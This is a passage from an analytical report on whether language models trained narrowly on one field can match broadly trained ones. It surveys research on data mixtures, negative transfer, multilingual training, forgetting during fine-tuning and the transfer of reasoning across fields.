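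However, the pure-code model was probably not very narrow. It answered 42.8% of MMLU's exam questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25%. A model that had seen only code would be unlikely to do so well, so the experiment presumably started from Alibaba's general Qwen2.5. If so, it shows what to add to a general model but provides little evidence about whether a coding model needs general training.

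In a later study, *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in 117 experiments with pure code, then repeated all of them with 30% text and again with 70%. They compared models that had received the same amount of code, so the text was additional training data. The text helped very small models that had received little code. At 31.6 million parameters, the mixture with 30% text stayed ahead until the model had received nearly 300 tokens of code per parameter. At 940 million parameters, pure code was better at every ratio of code to parameters. These comparisons come from curves fitted to the experiments. The result for the smallest size is apparently an extrapolation, because that size is below the range the researchers say they trained.

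This agrees with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that general text is most useful when field data is scarce. Luo and colleagues also found that code models need more data for their size than models of ordinary language do. At their largest compute budget, a model trained on 150 tokens per parameter did better than one trained on 20, the usual recommendation for general text. Developers may therefore run short of field data sooner than they expect, and so have a practical reason to add other material.

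Training on a wider range of data within the field seems safer. In another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models either on the same 64 billion tokens of one programming language twice, or on 64 billion tokens from each of two languages. Adding a second language helped for six of the seven languages studied. Adding C# cut the prediction error for Java by about a fifth, probably because the two languages are so similar. Python was the exception, and most additions made the results for it slightly worse. Because the comparison was with repeated data, the study does not show that a second language is better than new examples of the first.

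Most coding models still train on mixtures of code and other data. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a model whose developers started with a model of business text, trained it on code alone, and then tested adding other data. They settled on 78% code, 12% text and 10% mathematics. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training data of 10.6 trillion tokens that combines code with mathematics and general web pages. These choices reflect what developers want from the whole product, including the ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

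None of these tests shows which mixture would be best for a much larger model. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) finds that increasing the share of code helps on some tests and hurts on others, and that on several tests the effect reverses as models grow. The labels are also imprecise. Even "pure code" teaches some language, because it contains comments and function names in English. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) suggests that some benefits credited to code may come from documents that combine code with explanation and mathematics.

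Luo et al. and Yang et al. both judged models mainly by how well they predicted existing code. A model can become very good at that without learning to interpret a vague request, so a model trained only on code could score higher on this measure and still be a worse assistant.

### Could a designed curriculum replace breadth?

If broad training helps mainly because it includes the components of harder skills, a developer who knew those components could teach them directly. The parity experiment is an example, since its four simple tasks belong to the same field as the combined one. A more useful example is AlphaGeometry, which learned from millions of computer-generated theorems, ranging from trivial to difficult, and needed no general text.

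Simple exercises can also improve skills they don't cover. The exercises for phi-1 used only basic Python and did not include Pygame, a library for making games, but the model was better at using Pygame after training on them. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that the exercises helped the model reorganise what it had learned earlier. Their evidence is a handful of examples, but it suggests that a curriculum need not include every task the specialist will face.

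The balance of simple and harder examples in the training data also matters. Minniti and colleagues trained small networks on simple tasks and on harder ones built from them. When the harder examples were only slightly more common, the networks learned the simple tasks first and could build on them. When the harder examples were five times as common, most networks learned the harder tasks directly. This worked because the tasks were small. Michaud and colleagues' networks failed at the 16-position parity task without the simple tasks, so including too few simple examples there might bring no benefit.

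Researchers are still finding out what makes a curriculum effective. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that artificial textbooks work better when they are organised at the level of a whole book. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) finds that training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining still helps at larger scales, but not by giving the model a head start in grammar, so a curriculum can evidently help for reasons its designers didn't have in mind.

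The greatest difficulty is knowing which components to include. Michaud and colleagues knew the components of their task because they had invented it. A medical school's syllabus would supply many of the components of diagnosis, such as what a laboratory value measures and which drugs interact. It would probably leave out the everyday facts that defenders of breadth say nobody can list in advance. General text is a very inefficient curriculum, but it contains many of these facts without the developer having to anticipate them.

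A designed curriculum is therefore most promising where experts can list the skills needed and a program can check the answers, as in geometry, engineering calculations and code for an exact specification. For a medical adviser that reads letters from patients, developers would have to add lessons about shopping, work, families and embarrassment. The training data could still be much smaller than the internet and leave out most of history and popular culture. But the model would have a good deal of common sense, so its factual knowledge would be narrower than its abilities.

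Researchers could test the limits of this approach by training two medical models of the same size with the same computing power. Both would learn from the same clinical records, but one would also get general text and the other a curriculum of medical and everyday lessons. The most informative test cases, like that of the diabetic patient with failing eyesight, would depend on everyday facts that the curriculum's designers had not thought to include.

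## Negative transfer between broad and specialist training

The general text in such an experiment could also make a model worse at medicine. This would be negative transfer, for which *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) gives a simple formula:

gap = error with the other data − error without it

Both errors are measured on the target task. For a fair comparison, the two models need the same size, amount of target data and training method. The gap is positive if the other data did harm and negative if it helped.

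Suppose a developer trains two models with a billion parameters on the same ten billion tokens of clinical notes, and also trains one of them on ten billion tokens of case law. If the model trained only on the notes gets 20% of medical questions wrong and the other gets 23% wrong, the case law raised the error rate by 3 percentage points. If the second model had got only 17% wrong, the case law would have lowered the error rate by 3 points.

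*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) shows why the amount of target data has to be equal. The researchers trained models on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, raising English above about half made the models worse at predicting text in the other languages. When the researchers instead kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, the added English did no visible harm, even at 60% of the total. The models in the first test had done worse because they had less data in the other languages.

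Catastrophic forgetting is a related problem, in which a model loses a skill it already had while it trains on something new. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a tiny network to add numbers, then reverse their digits, then sort the digits, and finally add while keeping only the last three digits of the sum. Each time it learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Negative transfer can happen without forgetting. For example, a model that learns medicine and law together might never become as good at medicine as it would have if it had learned medicine alone.

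### Why one field can interfere with another

The most obvious cause is a shortage of room. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about two to four bits of information per parameter, so a small model that learns a lot of law has less space for medicine. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, built this competition into a formula for a model's error in field i:

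Lᵢ = cᵢ xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ (D hᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of the field's skills that the model has room for, D is the total amount of training data, and hᵢ is the field's share of that data. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The first term represents the competition among fields for the model's fixed capacity, where a field with a larger share of the data gets more capacity. The second term shrinks as the model trains on more data from the field.

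Suppose a model trains on 80% medicine and 20% law. For simplicity, assume both fields have the same c and a b of 1, and ignore the capacity that shared basic skills take up. Each field's capacity is then proportional to the square root of its share of the data, so medicine gets two-thirds. The first term for medicine is 50% higher than in a model of the same size trained on medicine alone. The mixed model would have to be one and a half times as large to make up the difference.

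Dai and Zheng tested the formula on billion-parameter models trained on various mixtures of 17 kinds of text. Its predictions for new mixtures were off by 1.5% on average. The best earlier formula was off by 2.2%, even though it had 595 fitted constants and theirs had 85. But the new formula assumes that fields share only basic skills and that every model learns them. It therefore cannot represent a case in which training on law makes a model better at medicine, so its accuracy is not evidence that broad training does harm overall.

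Two fields can also interfere in a model with enough capacity for both. Each training step calculates the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would increase error on the current examples fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. If legal examples push a parameter up by 0.3 and medical examples push it down by 0.2, it moves up by 0.1, which makes the model slightly worse at medicine. Training may eventually find values that suit both fields, but the conflict slows it down.

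Some conflicts come from differences in vocabulary and conventions between fields. "Discharge" can mean releasing a patient, cancelling a debt, or a battery losing its charge. In contract law, "consideration" is whatever each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. The surrounding text usually makes the meaning clear, but a small model may not have learned to use that context, and a short question may not contain enough of it. The medical model that labelled "tablet" as jargon may have had this problem. Fields also differ in what they count as a good answer. For example, a lawyer may want every exception listed, while an emergency doctor wants the dose first.

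### The curse of multilinguality

The best evidence on whether broader training reduces a model's skill in each area comes from models trained on many languages. In 2020 Conneau and colleagues reported that training a model of fixed size on more languages improved performance at first, especially for languages with little text, but eventually made it worse. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

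Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it in 774 training experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters. They fitted a formula to the error in a single language:

L = L∞ + A K^0.11 / N^α + B K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text in the language being tested, and L∞ is the error remaining with unlimited model size and data. The exponent 0.11 represents the curse. If K quadruples and nothing else changes, the middle term rises by about 16%. The exponent −0.04 represents positive transfer between languages, and the same change in K lowers the last term by about 5%.

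To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model would need to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total, which would take about 3.8 times as much computing power. Training four separate models of the original size, each on a quarter of the languages, would take four times as much. The single broad model therefore needs slightly less computing power, and 32% less text in each language.

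These are averages, and the effect varies greatly with the choice of languages. When Longpre and colleagues paired languages in models with two billion parameters, the languages typically interfered. On a scale where zero means no effect, the average was −0.23 for pairs that shared a script and −0.39 for pairs that didn't. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Except between closely related languages, whether one language helped another did not predict whether the second helped the first.

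Foroutan and colleagues found even less of a curse. They trained three-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion tokens of other languages. The error on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. However, this was a weak test of breadth, because the languages appeared in their natural proportions and the rarest ones presumably contributed very little text. When the researchers gave the rare languages a larger share, the error on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute the increase to the lower quality of the text in those languages, and add that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, whose share fell.

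*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images. Adding languages lowered performance on all five benchmarks when the data and computing power for each language were held fixed. A larger model trained on all the languages beat the smaller models, including those trained on fewer languages, on every benchmark, so greater size can make up for the loss. Showing that the loss had disappeared would require comparing the larger model with an equally large one trained on fewer languages.

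Negative transfer does not seem inevitable. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) reports little evidence that small models learn their first language less well when they train on two. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied the mathematics of multilingual models in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*. A language model represents a word's meaning as a list of numbers. They proved that these lists can keep the same meanings close together across languages, and different meanings apart, if a few extra numbers identify the language. The amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and as few as 30 extra numbers could be enough for 7,000 languages. They conclude that the curse of multilinguality, in which models get worse at individual languages as more are added, comes from real data and training conditions. Their proof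 shows that a good arrangement exists, but training may not produce it.

Adding a language is also easier than adding a profession. "Dog" and "Hund" mean the same thing, so a model that learns German can reuse most of what it learned about the world in English. A model that learns contract law after cardiology has many new facts to store and probably less to reuse. The small losses measured for languages may therefore understate the losses from adding unrelated fields.

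### One design for every field

Breadth can also be a disadvantage before training starts, because developers have to choose a single network design for all the data. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies one element of that design, the nonlinearities, which are simple functions that determine how strongly a signal passes from one part of a network to the next. Most language models use one of a few standard functions.

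The researchers replaced the standard curves with adjustable ones, each defined by 64 points. They first trained several models on one kind of data while adjusting the curves to suit it. They then froze the curves, discarded everything else, and trained new models from scratch with the frozen curves. Typically only 128 numbers carried over, so any improvement had to come from a better design rather than stored facts.

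On school mathematics, tuned curves improved accuracy by 3.5 to 7.5% for models trained on a single type of question, but by only 1.3% for a model trained on many types. Curves tuned for mathematics did worse than standard ones on ordinary language and code, and most did not work well even for other types of mathematics question. Curves tuned for ordinary language did about as well as the standard ones on mathematics and better on language and code.

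These results suggest that a standard design is a compromise, and that a specialist could gain more from abandoning it. They don't measure negative transfer directly, because the experiments compare two designs rather than training with and without other data. The models were also tiny, with 40 to 120 million parameters, and Teney and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger ones would benefit. They would rather combine several specialised ways of learning inside a general model than replace general models with specialists.

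### When specialist training damages general skills

Specialist training often harms abilities outside the field much more than broad training harms specialist ability. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* reports scores for Qwen3-8B before and after tuning on chemistry, physics or translation between English and eight less common languages. It compares full tuning, which can change every parameter, with a method that changes only 20 of the model's layers. The tests outside the field cover complex reasoning, mathematics and coding.

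| Field | Version | Task it trained on | Other tests in the field | Tests outside the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Original | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Chemistry | Full tuning | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Chemistry | Selected layers | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Physics | Original | 90.2 | 68.6 | 42.2 |
| Physics | Full tuning | 90.7 | 68.4 | 16.3 |
| Physics | Selected layers | 93.7 | 70.1 | 38.5 |
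| Translation | Original | 29.5 | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| Translation | Full tuning | 35.9 | 23.9 | 6.9 |
| Translation | Selected layers | 35.7 | 44.0 | 39.1 |

In chemistry, full tuning gave by far the best score on the trained task but lowered the model's score outside the field by about a fifth. In physics, full tuning cut the outside score by more than half for a gain of half a point, and the lighter method was better on every measure. So specialist training can cause a large loss of general ability that isn't necessary for expertise.

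Some of the lost ability was useful within the specialist field itself. After full tuning on translation, the model's score for reasoning in the same eight languages fell by almost half. With no worked reasoning to imitate, the fully tuned chemistry model largely stopped reasoning properly. The share of its answers with a complete section of reasoning fell from 87.9% to 8.9%, and the average length of that section fell from about 2,500 words to 233. Exam scores might understate how much this loss would matter to a chemist with an unusual problem.

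Medical tuning can cause similar side effects. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three general models on 5.1 billion words of German medical text. Average scores on German medical tests rose from 59.1% to 64.9% for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, and from 49.7% to 56.3% for a Mistral model of similar size. But the models became worse at following instructions. The researchers restored part of this ability by blending each tuned model's parameters with those of its original.

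The merged Mistral model scored slightly higher on the medical tests, but it mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original, so a German hospital could hardly use it. The merged Qwen model did not have this problem, and a language model acting as judge preferred its answers to the original's about twice as often as the reverse. With a 24-billion-parameter model, the judge preferred the original, even though the merged version had better test scores.

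Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that each model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Average scores can hide these losses, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same average. Turning general Qwen models into coding and mathematics specialists caused low to moderate forgetting, with more in mathematics. The specialists were also worse at following instructions. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then continue writing code.

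One of the specialist mathematics models could handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, while Harmon and colleagues allowed most models 32,000. Four thousand tokens is enough for a school math problem, but a long patient record would not fit in a medical model with the same limit.

### Size, mixing and replay

Developers can prevent much of this damage with replay, which means mixing some of the old data into the new training. Marek and colleagues found that it works even when the old data is unavailable, because a language model can write a substitute. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general model, nothing but the marker that starts a text, it produced passages resembling its original training data, such as the title of a clinical trial and an essay on Cinderella. They then trained the model to write code for designing computer chips, using this objective:

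total error = error on the new data + λ × change in the model's predictions on the old text

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour, and this almost eliminated the loss in general knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning caused. But when the researchers trained the model on another model's training data without penalising changes in its predictions, it forgot more than it did with no replay.

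Replay cannot give a model more capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two copies of a network with six million parameters and then trained both on Spanish. The copy pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and had little capacity left, so it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In further tests, larger models forgot less, although replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

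By contrast, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that larger models seemed to forget more under a common method of light tuning. A tuned model with 14 billion parameters ended up with less general ability than an untuned one with 1.5 billion. Replay cut the forgetting to about a third without reducing what the models learned. The findings probably conflict because spare capacity makes it possible to keep old skills, but ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to encourage it. Larger models also have more general ability to lose.

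The best amount of replay changes during training, because some abilities fade sooner than others. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitored what a model was forgetting and replayed more of that material. This matched or beat both fixed mixtures tuned in advance and model merging, which Harmon and colleagues had found unreliable.

General data can even improve the specialist skill. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites an experiment by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text let a model learn its target task with as little as half the usual data. But in the paper's own experiments, models did better when they had seen the field's data during initial pretraining, no matter how much general text the researchers replayed later. A developer who wants the best specialist may therefore need to mix broad and specialist data from the beginning, which someone adapting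 a finished general model cannot do.

A broad start also stops helping when field data is abundant. Longpre and colleagues trained models with two billion parameters on single languages, starting either from scratch or from a model that had already learned many languages. The models with the broad start did better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This resembles the "ossification" that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small models trained on Python. Most professions, unlike programming, don't have enough text to reach that point. The German medical collection, for example, had only 5.1 billion words.

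Broad training appears to hurt performance less as models grow, at least up to the eight billion parameters that Longpre and colleagues tested. Leading general models are far larger, so the harm may be very small for them, but nobody has published an equally careful test at that scale.

### Which systems negative transfer favours

If negative transfer were strong, the best medical model would be one trained without legal judgments or novels. Hospitals would choose narrow systems for their accuracy, and a rule restricting general AI would do them little harm. If negative transfer is weak, or if general data helps, developers who want the best medical model will keep the general data, and a rule requiring them to remove it would make the model worse or more expensive.

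The evidence mostly supports the second case. Adding languages has reduced performance slightly, which a moderately larger model can make up for, and general text often helps when field data is scarce. The large losses from specialist tuning do not change this conclusion, because they affect abilities that specialists often need, and developers can avoid most of the losses by tuning fewer layers or using replay. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to make their specialist models narrow, and regulators who want narrow systems could not rely on the market to produce them.

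Small models are the main exception. A hospital may want a model small enough to run on its own computers. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. A model trained on that much data has no spare capacity, so it can learn more medicine only by losing other knowledge. Leaving celebrity news and football results out of its training data could therefore make it better at assisting doctors.

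## Whether reasoning learned in one field carries over to others

Leaving football results out of a small medical model's training data might improve the model, but leaving out mathematics and programming might not, because those subjects could teach it reasoning that also helps with patients. Whether this happens depends on whether a general model's breadth comes from many separate circuits or from a single algorithm that it applies to everything, a question Michaud and colleagues raise at the end of their study of narrow AI. A circuit here is a group of connected parts inside a network that together do one job, such as adding two numbers.

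### Many circuits or one algorithm

If general models consist of separate circuits for different fields, developers should be able to build strong narrow models. A medical model would need only the circuits for medicine, which a developer could copy from a general model or train directly. It could match the general model at diagnosis without being able to write software.

If a single algorithm does the reasoning in every field, a model as good at diagnosis as the best general model would have to contain that algorithm. It could then reason about any subject it had information on. Making the model unable to reason about other subjects would mean weakening the algorithm, which would also make the model worse at medicine.

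A model might also use some circuits in many fields and others in only one. Finding a bug in a program and finding the cause of a fever both involve listing possible causes and ruling them out. The two tasks may share a circuit for this, though one also requires knowledge of code and the other knowledge of infections. If so, a specialist model could omit many of a general model's circuits but would still need the shared ones.

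### Why good models tend to be good at everything

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To measure this tendency, psychologists find the weighted average of the test scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between people. With five tests, that share would be about a fifth if the scores were unrelated and 100% if they rose and fell together perfectly. For people it is typically 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

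The figure for language models is usually higher. Krakauer reports that *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found about 66% across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer himself found 90% for 19 models on five. The figure depends heavily on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used more varied tests, including understanding videos and building factories in a computer game, and one dimension captured only about half of the differences in scores.

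Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI therefore combines benchmarks into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model one ability score and places the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale.

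These correlations might seem to show that skill in one field depends on skill in others, but they could also appear if every skill were completely separate. Imagine that a company trains several models on law and chemistry, and that neither subject helps with the other:

| Imaginary model | Legal questions | Chemistry questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 35% |
| Medium | 60% | 55% |
| Large | 80% | 75% |
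| Large, with no chemistry training | 80% | 25% |

In the first three rows, the scores correlate perfectly because each larger model had more capacity and more data for both subjects. Only the last row shows that legal skill did not depend on chemistry. If that model had scored 65% on the legal questions, chemistry training would have contributed to legal skill. Collections of benchmark results contain hardly any models like the one in the last row, because companies rarely train a large language model without an entire subject, and specialized models such as AlphaFold cannot answer legal questions.

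Researchers can partly correct for this problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for the number of parameters in each model. He argues that the apparent general ability is best explained as a proxy for size, although size accounts for only about 47% of the variation in it. Krakauer instead removed the steady improvement associated with later release dates, which lowered his figure from 90% to 77%. A large common dimension remains after both corrections, but neither removes every advantage one developer may have over another, such as better training data in all subjects.

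The remaining correlations also form clusters. After Krakauer's correction, the correlation was 0.90 between school arithmetic and short programming tasks, and 0.86 between competition mathematics and hard science questions, but only 0.47 between school arithmetic and hard science. One of Kearns's clusters includes counting objects and reading tables, while another consists mainly of tasks that require keeping track of many steps. Tasks seem to cluster more by the kind of thinking they require than by subject, which would make sense if models reuse some circuits across fields. This evidence is only suggestive, because Krakauer had few models and all of Kearns's tasks came from one collection of multiple-choice questions.

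Epoch AI calls the two main explanations "deep" and "contingent". Under the deep explanation, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. Under the contingent explanation, developers work on each skill separately, and they work on many skills because customers want models that have them.

Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in the second-largest dimension of its data, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, as one would expect if Anthropic had concentrated on computer tasks and the benefits had not spread. Further evidence is that developers spend heavily on practice tasks for particular industries, such as the legal tasks that Harvey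 used to train Tenet. However, the second dimension was barely distinguishable from noise, and companies might buy legal practice tasks even if training on them also improved other skills.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

A better test is to train a model in one field and measure how its performance changes in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model that had only been pretrained, and trained copies of it only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct worked solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

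| Test | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Hard science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

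Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised its score on every other test in the table, while imitation made it worse at programming, medicine, following instructions and common sense about time. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports the same contrast within mathematics. Training a model to find counterexamples improved its scores on four other mathematics tests, and the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

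The likely reason is that imitation trains a model to reproduce another model's wording, including choices that have nothing to do with mathematics. Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model can already produce, so the model has to change less. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also affected many irrelevant words. Their measurements of the models' internal activity support this explanation less clearly. On tests that need little reasoning, the activity shifted almost as much after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitation (38.2), even though average scores rose after reinforcement learning and fell by more than half after imitation.

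Some of the gains probably have little to do with reasoning. The original model had no training in answering questions, so it may have lost many marks by giving answers in the wrong format, especially in planning. Reinforcement learning added 42.7 points in competition mathematics but only 2.6 in medicine, one of the smallest gains, presumably because practising mathematics can't teach a model which drugs interact.

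Reasoning skills can also carry over from puzzles to mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on logic puzzles after pretraining, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The researchers suggest that the two fields share operations such as proposing a hypothesis, checking a step and going back after a mistake. The model had presumably learned a lot of mathematics during pretraining, so the puzzles may have taught it to use that knowledge better.

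Training on mathematics does not necessarily help with puzzles. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on other subjects improved logic and puzzle scores much less than mathematics and science scores. Training on puzzles raised the puzzle score to about 30%, while training on anything else improved it little or not at all. The researchers suspect that the pretraining data contained too few puzzles. If they are right, reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills the model already has from pretraining, and training in one field helps with another only if the model has already learned something about both.

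In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on world knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% gain would take a model from 50% of reasoning questions correct to about 54%.

Jackson Petty and colleagues found more mixed effects the same year. A larger share of code in the training data made their models better at mathematics and tasks with highly structured answers, but it could make them worse at grammar and factual knowledge about the world. Training on code therefore seems to help most with tasks that resemble code.

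These experiments show that training in one field can help with another, but not that it is necessary. A model might get the same benefit from more examples in the second field, although the models in the parity experiment could not. The experiments on mathematics and puzzles all started with broadly pretrained models, so they provide no evidence about a specialist without that pretraining.

The results nevertheless suggest an answer between the two extremes of Michaud and colleagues' question, in which models probably share some reasoning circuits between fields but also need a lot of knowledge and skill specific to each one. Practising puzzles improved mathematics, which should not have happened if every skill had its own circuit. The benefits of better mathematical reasoning also varied more across fields than we would expect if one algorithm did everything.

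### Tasks that are hard to check

The uneven abilities of leading models are further evidence that improvement in one area does not automatically carry over to others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that success on easily verified tasks is a good guide to performance on open-ended ones.

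They base this partly on a test of whether AI agents can do research. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on two open problems in AI, from the same starting points as two human teams. It had a computing budget but no scientific help. The agent did a lot of engineering and wrote two papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who wrote the human papers scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful methods and concluded that no method of that kind could work.

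This study is small, and the reviewers knew they were judging an AI's work on their own topics. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of similar abilities at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reportedly found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, as measured by how long a task would take a person. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, however, its staff found little of use in the results. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

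Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation for this gap. Developers can automatically reward a model for writing a program that runs or solving a mathematics problem, but rewarding it for choosing a good research question is much harder. If a single algorithm produced both skills, practice at proofs should also make a model better at choosing questions, though perhaps too slowly to close the gap. Open-ended work may also depend on standards that researchers rarely write down, so models may lack knowledge of those standards rather than a separate kind of reasoning.

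In medicine, a developer can check whether a model calculated a dose correctly, but may have no reference answer for whether it should have asked a diabetic patient about eyesight. Extra training in mathematics could therefore make a medical model better at calculations without giving it the judgement to ask that question.

Leading models can also fail at tasks that are easy to do and to check. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave them simple problems in *Humanity's First Exam*, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Visual perception was involved in 73% of wrong answers in the study, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.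 Seeing and reasoning therefore appear to be at least partly separate abilities, so a model that reasons well could still read medical scans poorly.

### What human experts suggest

Human expertise also depends heavily on knowledge of the particular field. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. When the position came from a real game, a master could place about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master lost this advantage. Later studies found that masters remember random positions slightly better than beginners, but most of their skill comes from recognising patterns they have learned from real games.

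In 1978, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka found something similar in doctors. Doctors generally formed a few hypotheses early and then tested them, whether or not they were especially good at diagnosis. A doctor's success on one case was a poor predictor of success on another. Differences in success seemed to come mainly from what each doctor knew about the particular problem.

General intelligence still predicts how well people learn. In a 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and success in job training at 0.56, although later researchers have questioned the statistical corrections behind such estimates. People may therefore rely on general ability more when acquiring expertise than when using it, and the same may be true of models.

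There are several reasons not to rely on this analogy. Every doctor and chess player in these studies, like the trainee medical assistants, already had common sense. Tests of general intelligence compare people whose brains have broadly the same design. As Krakauer points out, developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping text and aim for high scores on known benchmarks. A common dimension in models' scores may therefore have a different cause from that in people's scores.

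People also have to specialise because their time is limited. A doctor who wanted to master law and chemistry would have to spend years away from medicine, whereas a large model can learn all three in one training run. The narrowness of human experts is therefore little evidence that narrow training would produce the best medical model. Researchers can try to approximate a model with no knowledge outside medicine and test how well it handles medical tasks, which they cannot do with a doctor.

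## How much general capability remains after narrowing

Developers can approximate a doctor who knows only medicine by taking a general model and removing as much of the rest as they can. There is a simple argument that they can't remove very much:

1. Useful expertise in an open field, such as medicine or law, where a case can turn on almost any fact about the world, draws on general abilities like understanding ordinary language and ruling out explanations.
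2. Developers who want to keep the expertise therefore have to keep those abilities.
3. The same abilities are useful for many other tasks.
4. A narrowed model that is still useful therefore stays largely general.

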